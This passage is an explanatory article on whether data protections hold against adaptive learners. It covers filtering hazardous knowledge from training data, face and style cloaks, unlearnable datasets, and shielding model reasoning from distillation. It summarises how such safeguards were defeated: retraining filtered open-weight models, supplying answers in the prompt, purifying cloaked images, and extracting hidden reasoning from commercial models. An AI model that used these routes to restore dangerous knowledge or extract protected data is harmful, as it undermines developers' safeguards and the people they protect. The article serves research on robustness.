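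This retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much genuinely dangerous material retraining would need, or how much harder it would be to assemble. The models were also weaker than others of their size, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous project.

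Also training the filtered models on documents rewritten to contain false information about the same topics did not help, and often raised their scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering a model's training data also doesn't stop it from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues preceded each question with a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Someone could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine, although a person who can find the text that way may not need the model much. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even with the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

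Filtering has a mixed record on other kinds of knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrower topics, and that one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It's also unclear how to filter subjects like computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after a long training run, and might then have to start again.

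Filtering has done little to prevent bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this is because a filter can remove the few documents that contain a precise fact, but a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact.

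## Does the party that trains last always win?

The party that trains last doesn't always win, but it has a large advantage. A learner who has copied published data can try new methods on them for years, while the protector can't change the copies. Still, the learner may never find a method that works, or may find one only after the data are no longer worth having. A company that sells a model's answers can at least change its future answers.

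### The commit-once argument

Most experiments on protection resemble a game in which the protector and the learner each move once. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected that the real contest has many rounds. In each round of their dynamic game, the protector publishes more pictures and the learner trains on any of those it has collected so far. Both can change their methods between rounds. Their argument rests on four premises:

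1. Once the learner has copied a picture, the protector can't change the perturbation in that copy.
2. The learner keeps its copies, and they stay useful for a long time.
3. Sooner or later, the learner gets a training method that works despite the perturbations in the old copies.
4. The old copies are enough on their own, so the learner can ignore everything published later.

If all four hold, the protection fails eventually, however good the protector's later tools are. In symbols, the learner succeeds in round *i* if:

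train_i(D₁, …, D_j) recognises the person, for at least one j ≤ i

Here D₁ to D_j are the pictures published in rounds 1 to *j*, and train_i is any method available in round *i*. The learner beats the protector if any such attempt succeeds.

Suppose a woman posts 20 portraits a year for three years. She starts with cloak A. When a new extractor comes out that cloak A doesn't fool, she switches to cloak B, which fools it. A year later she switches again, to a stronger cloak C.

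| Round | New portraits | Company's extractor | Stored portraits that match her real face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 with cloak A | Old | None | Misidentified |
| 2 | 20 with cloak B | New | 20 with cloak A | Recognised |
| 3 | 20 with cloak C | New | 20 with cloak A | Recognised |

Cloaks B and C work perfectly, but they don't help her, because the company matches the street camera's picture to the portraits from the first year. Something similar happened in Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests when people switched to the new version of Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race in which better cloaks counter better models.

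The woman also knows less than the company does. The company, like anyone else, can usually try out a cloaking tool, but it keeps its model private, so she can't check whether her cloak works.

The first premise is hard to dispute for pictures posted in public. The second is plausible for faces, since a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30. The third is a prediction about future methods, and the argument can't be more certain than that prediction.

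### What is moving second worth?

Suppose the protector can add either fine noise or a tint to the pictures, and the learner can either compress them or convert them to greyscale. The table gives the learner's accuracy for each combination. The figures are invented but loosely follow the tests of DUNE, which combines noise and tint.

| Protection | Compression | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Fine noise | 80% | 15% |
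| Tint | 20% | 65% |
| Both | 30% | 12% |

If only the first two protections exist and the protector has to publish first, her best choice is the tint. The learner then uses greyscale and gets 65% accuracy. If the learner had to announce its method first, it would choose compression, the protector would respond with the tint, and accuracy would be 20%, so the learner gains 45 points of accuracy by moving second.

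Once the protector can combine noise and tint, the learner gets only 30%, even though it still moves second. In any game of this kind, moving second never hurts a player, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. The learner benefits more from being able to add columns to the table after the protector has chosen a row. In the real tests of DUNE, a diffusion purifier did far better than compression or greyscale.

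Allouah and colleagues describe distillation with the same order of moves. The teacher company first chooses how to alter its answers, within a limit on how far they may depart from the normal ones. The student then chooses how much weight to give each answer, also within a limit. They prove that a best choice exists for each side. How much the student learns when both make their best choices depends on the limits, so moving last doesn't guarantee the student everything it wants.

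### Old perturbations and newer models

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested whether perturbations keep working on later models. They used ImageNet because many trained models for it are available from different years. They imagined a protector in 2015 who computed adversarial examples against four leading models of the time, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. The perturbations could change brightness by up to 16 levels, twice the usual limit. The four models' top five guesses included the right category for 93% of the original photos and none of the perturbed ones.

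They then tested 14 models, proposed between December 2015 and October 2020, on the same altered photos. The table shows how often five of these models ranked the correct category first.

| Model | Year | Ordinary photos | Altered photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% |
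| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The perturbations clearly became less effective against newer models, though not steadily, since the 2019 model in the table did worse than the 2018 one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call them "near-ineffective" against later models. That is fair if the model gets five guesses, because ViT-16's accuracy then fell only from 97% to 86%. With one guess, its accuracy still fell by 26 points.

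ViT-16 is a transformer, while all four of the 2015 models are convolutional networks. The perturbations may have weakened because the newer model has a different architecture, rather than because it processes images more like people do. The reason hardly matters to a learner who is waiting, since any model unaffected by the perturbations will do.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment altered photos given to already trained models, not photos used for training. The result still applies fairly well to facial recognition, which usually relies on an already trained feature extractor. It is weaker evidence about unlearnable datasets, where the perturbation has to affect training itself. There, the better evidence is that models pretrained on other pictures recovered much of the lost accuracy without any countermeasure.

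### Can data stay usable but not learnable?

A second argument supports the prediction that some method of learning from protected pictures will eventually work. If people can still use a protected picture, it still contains the information they use. For example, someone who had only seen protected photos of okapis could easily recognise an okapi at the zoo. A learner that perceived pictures as people do could therefore learn from protected pictures too.

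This shows that a person can learn from the pictures. It doesn't prove that any known way of training a computer will work, or show what resources it would need. Tao and colleagues' theorem about small perturbations leaves a similar gap. Javaheri and colleagues are also careful about this for model answers, writing that if altered answers keep the meaning of the full reasoning, it "should be possible" to reconstruct something close to it.

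In one test, a small model with 3 billion weights was given a summary of the teacher's reasoning and the final answer, and asked to write out the steps in full. Those steps only had to be about as useful for training as the original reasoning; they didn't have to match it. Such a weak model was enough because filling in the steps of a maths problem is much easier with good hints than from scratch.

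Two papers from 2023 support the argument as it applies to pictures. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* reports that networks get trapped in learning the perturbation, and that guiding their early layers towards the pictures' content was crucial for getting them out. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* used similar, unprotected pictures from elsewhere to learn what such pictures normally look like, then moved the protected ones towards that norm. This worked even when the other pictures were quite different. A protector can't prevent this, because she has no control over what strangers publish.

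Zhang and colleagues offer the best counterargument. In their survey, they expect protective perturbations to remain useful for a long time. Researchers have known about adversarial examples for more than a decade, and no new model design or increase in scale has eliminated them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trained by gradients will keep relying on faint patterns that people ignore. If so, models may never perceive images exactly as people do.

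A lasting difference between people and models means that for every model, someone can find a perturbation that fools it. But the protector needs a single perturbation, chosen today, that fools every model a learner might use later. For example, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' version of CLIP recognised most people who had used LowKey. They note that someone could still design a new cloak to fool CLIP. That cloak would not help people whose LowKey photos the company already had.

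How widely the argument applies also depends on what people want from the data. Friends want a portrait to show who is in it, and an artist's followers want to see her style, but the protection is meant to hide these from models. A customer who only wants the answer to a sum, however, doesn't need the reasoning, the part most useful to a rival, so a company can withhold it. Similarly, a model that never learned about dangerous biology can still be useful for almost everything else.

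### Data that lose their value

The commit-once argument assumes that old copies stay useful, so it fails for data that soon lose their value. A clothing shop, for example, may only want to stop rivals from training on this season's pictures until the season ends. If the protection holds for six months and the pictures are worthless after four, the shop has got what it wanted, even if models can learn from the pictures five years later.

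Temporary protection helps only if it works at the start, and several tools failed even then. The first version of Fawkes failed against most of the feature extractors that already existed. Hönig and colleagues removed style cloaks with image-processing techniques that predate the cloaks, and they believe that even unskilled imitators could have done so from the beginning. A shop that needs four months of protection therefore has to know how well its tool works against adaptive learners today.

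Faces and established artistic styles are at the other extreme. The people who use cloaks for these usually want protection for years.

### Learners who don't bother

The argument is about what a learner can do, but many companies may never try. Someone who scrapes a billion pictures has little reason to study the few that are cloaked. This narrows the conclusion but leaves the premises intact. The protection may hold for years against a particular company if it keeps its old model or deletes its old data.

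Even a company that doesn't know about cloaks may upgrade its extractor and reprocess its old pictures with the new one, so anyone who cloaks their pictures is relying on the company not to upgrade.

A company may also adapt to cloaking by accident. Some people forget to cloak a few of their photos, or their friends post uncloaked ones. An extractor trained on cloaked and uncloaked photos under the same name learns to treat them alike. The researchers trained extractors this way on purpose to defeat Fawkes and LowKey. As more people use cloaks carelessly, scrapers collect more of these mixed sets of photos.

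A law that made companies delete scraped photos would help the protector more than the companies' laziness would, because they would have no old copies to return to. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people should look to legislation instead of technology.

### A secret for each user

Adaptive learners usually beat a public tool by running it on their own pictures and training on the results. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key. A cloaking tool could follow this principle by giving each user a secret random key that determined her perturbation. A company could then train on any number of other perturbations without learning to ignore hers.

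Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention this possibility and call designing such a tool an open problem. The key would have to make users' perturbations so different that resisting some of them didn't help with the rest. Their detector suggests that this is hard. Trained only on photos cloaked with Fawkes, it identified photos cloaked with LowKey, another team's tool, with 99.4% accuracy. When trained on LowKey photos instead, it caught only 44% of Fawkes photos.

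Keeping some choices secret hasn't been enough to protect unlearnable datasets either. Learners recovered most of the accuracy lost to autoregressive noise, despite its random starting values, and a good part of the accuracy lost to CUDA, despite its secret filters.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) considers the same idea for computer chips, whose power use can reveal the data they are processing. It describes a fixed perturbation that follows a public rule as mere obfuscation, and predicts that a fresh secret pattern for each calculation would hold up better against an attacker who adapts. This defense doesn't work for published photos, which keep the perturbation they were posted with.

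Even a perfectly secret key would protect only against models trained on the tool's perturbations. A new extractor that happened to be unaffected by this kind of perturbation would also be unaffected by the woman's, even if her key stayed secret. Secret randomness therefore blocks one way around the perturbation but doesn't refute any of the four premises.

### Providers who change their future answers

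A company that sells access to a language model can't take back the answers a rival has already saved, but the rival can learn from them only what the model could do at the time. Those answers aren't enough for a rival that wants to match the newest models. It also needs answers from the next model, and the company can decide how to protect those after seeing how the last protection failed.

Companies already make changes of this kind. According to Libon and colleagues, many used to show customers the probability of each token but have since restricted this because it made models easier to copy. In a more recent case, Javaheri and colleagues wanted to compare the full hidden reasoning of three commercial models with summaries of it. They used a known extraction method to get the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, but the method no longer worked on Gemini because Google had fixed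 the flaw by the time they ran the experiment. The fix stopped further collection, but people who had already extracted reasoning still had it.

Within each round, the rival still trains last, and the company usually can't see the result unless the rival releases its model. The company controls access, so it can slow the collection or close accounts if it notices in time. This puts it in a much better position than an artist, though it still can't undo a loss.

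Websites that use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, are in an even better position. They can replace their puzzles whenever programs learn to solve them, and there is little to gain from solving the old ones. Zhang and colleagues count CAPTCHAs with adversarial perturbations as another protective use of the technique.

### How good is the evidence?

Libon and colleagues point out that defences in neighbouring fields have also done well against a fixed opponent and then failed against one that adapts. Their examples include defences against adversarial examples and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. In those two cases the developer commits to a model first and the person who alters the inputs moves second, whereas with style cloaks the person who alters the pictures moves first. Perturbations have thus tended to work when their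 makers moved second and fail when they moved first, which suggests that the order of moves matters and not just the weakness of particular tools.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists 48 methods for making data unlearnable, including style cloaks and poisons. It classes 25 of them as non-adaptive and only three as evaluated on outside systems or people. These labels are rough, since Glaze is among the 25 even though its developers tried several countermeasures. The small scale of the experiments could favour either side. A large company has better models and more computing power than a university, but learners in the experiments found it harder to restore accuracy on larger pictures than on the tiny ones in CIFAR-10.

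The best-known failures also involve a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both the 2021 study of face cloaks and the 2024 study of style cloaks. Tramèr also worked on Libon and colleagues' paper, and Carlini on the 2024 re-test of safeguards for open-weight models. A single team in Chicago built three of the protections, Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade. Other groups, including those behind LightShed, APBench and the tests with reinforcement learning, have since reached similar conclusions about different protections, so the pattern doesn't depend on two researchers' judgement. Artists' views are largely missing. A few told Hönig and colleagues that the imitations of their work were successful, but there were too few for a statistical result.

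Publication habits probably make protections look worse than they are. Researchers can publish a successful attack on a popular tool, but usually not a failed one. They also have reason to pick tools that many people use or that look weak. The share of tested protections that failed may therefore be higher than the share of all protections that would fail.

The same habits make it hard to judge a protection that nobody has broken. Suppose half of all new protections are truly robust, outsiders make a serious attempt on one in five, and such an attempt breaks 90% of the weak ones. If all we know is that no break has appeared, the chance that a protection is robust rises only from 50% to 55%. If a competent team reports that it tried and failed, the chance rises to 91%. BAIT and DUNE are closer to the first case, since the published countermeasures against them come mainly from their own inventors.
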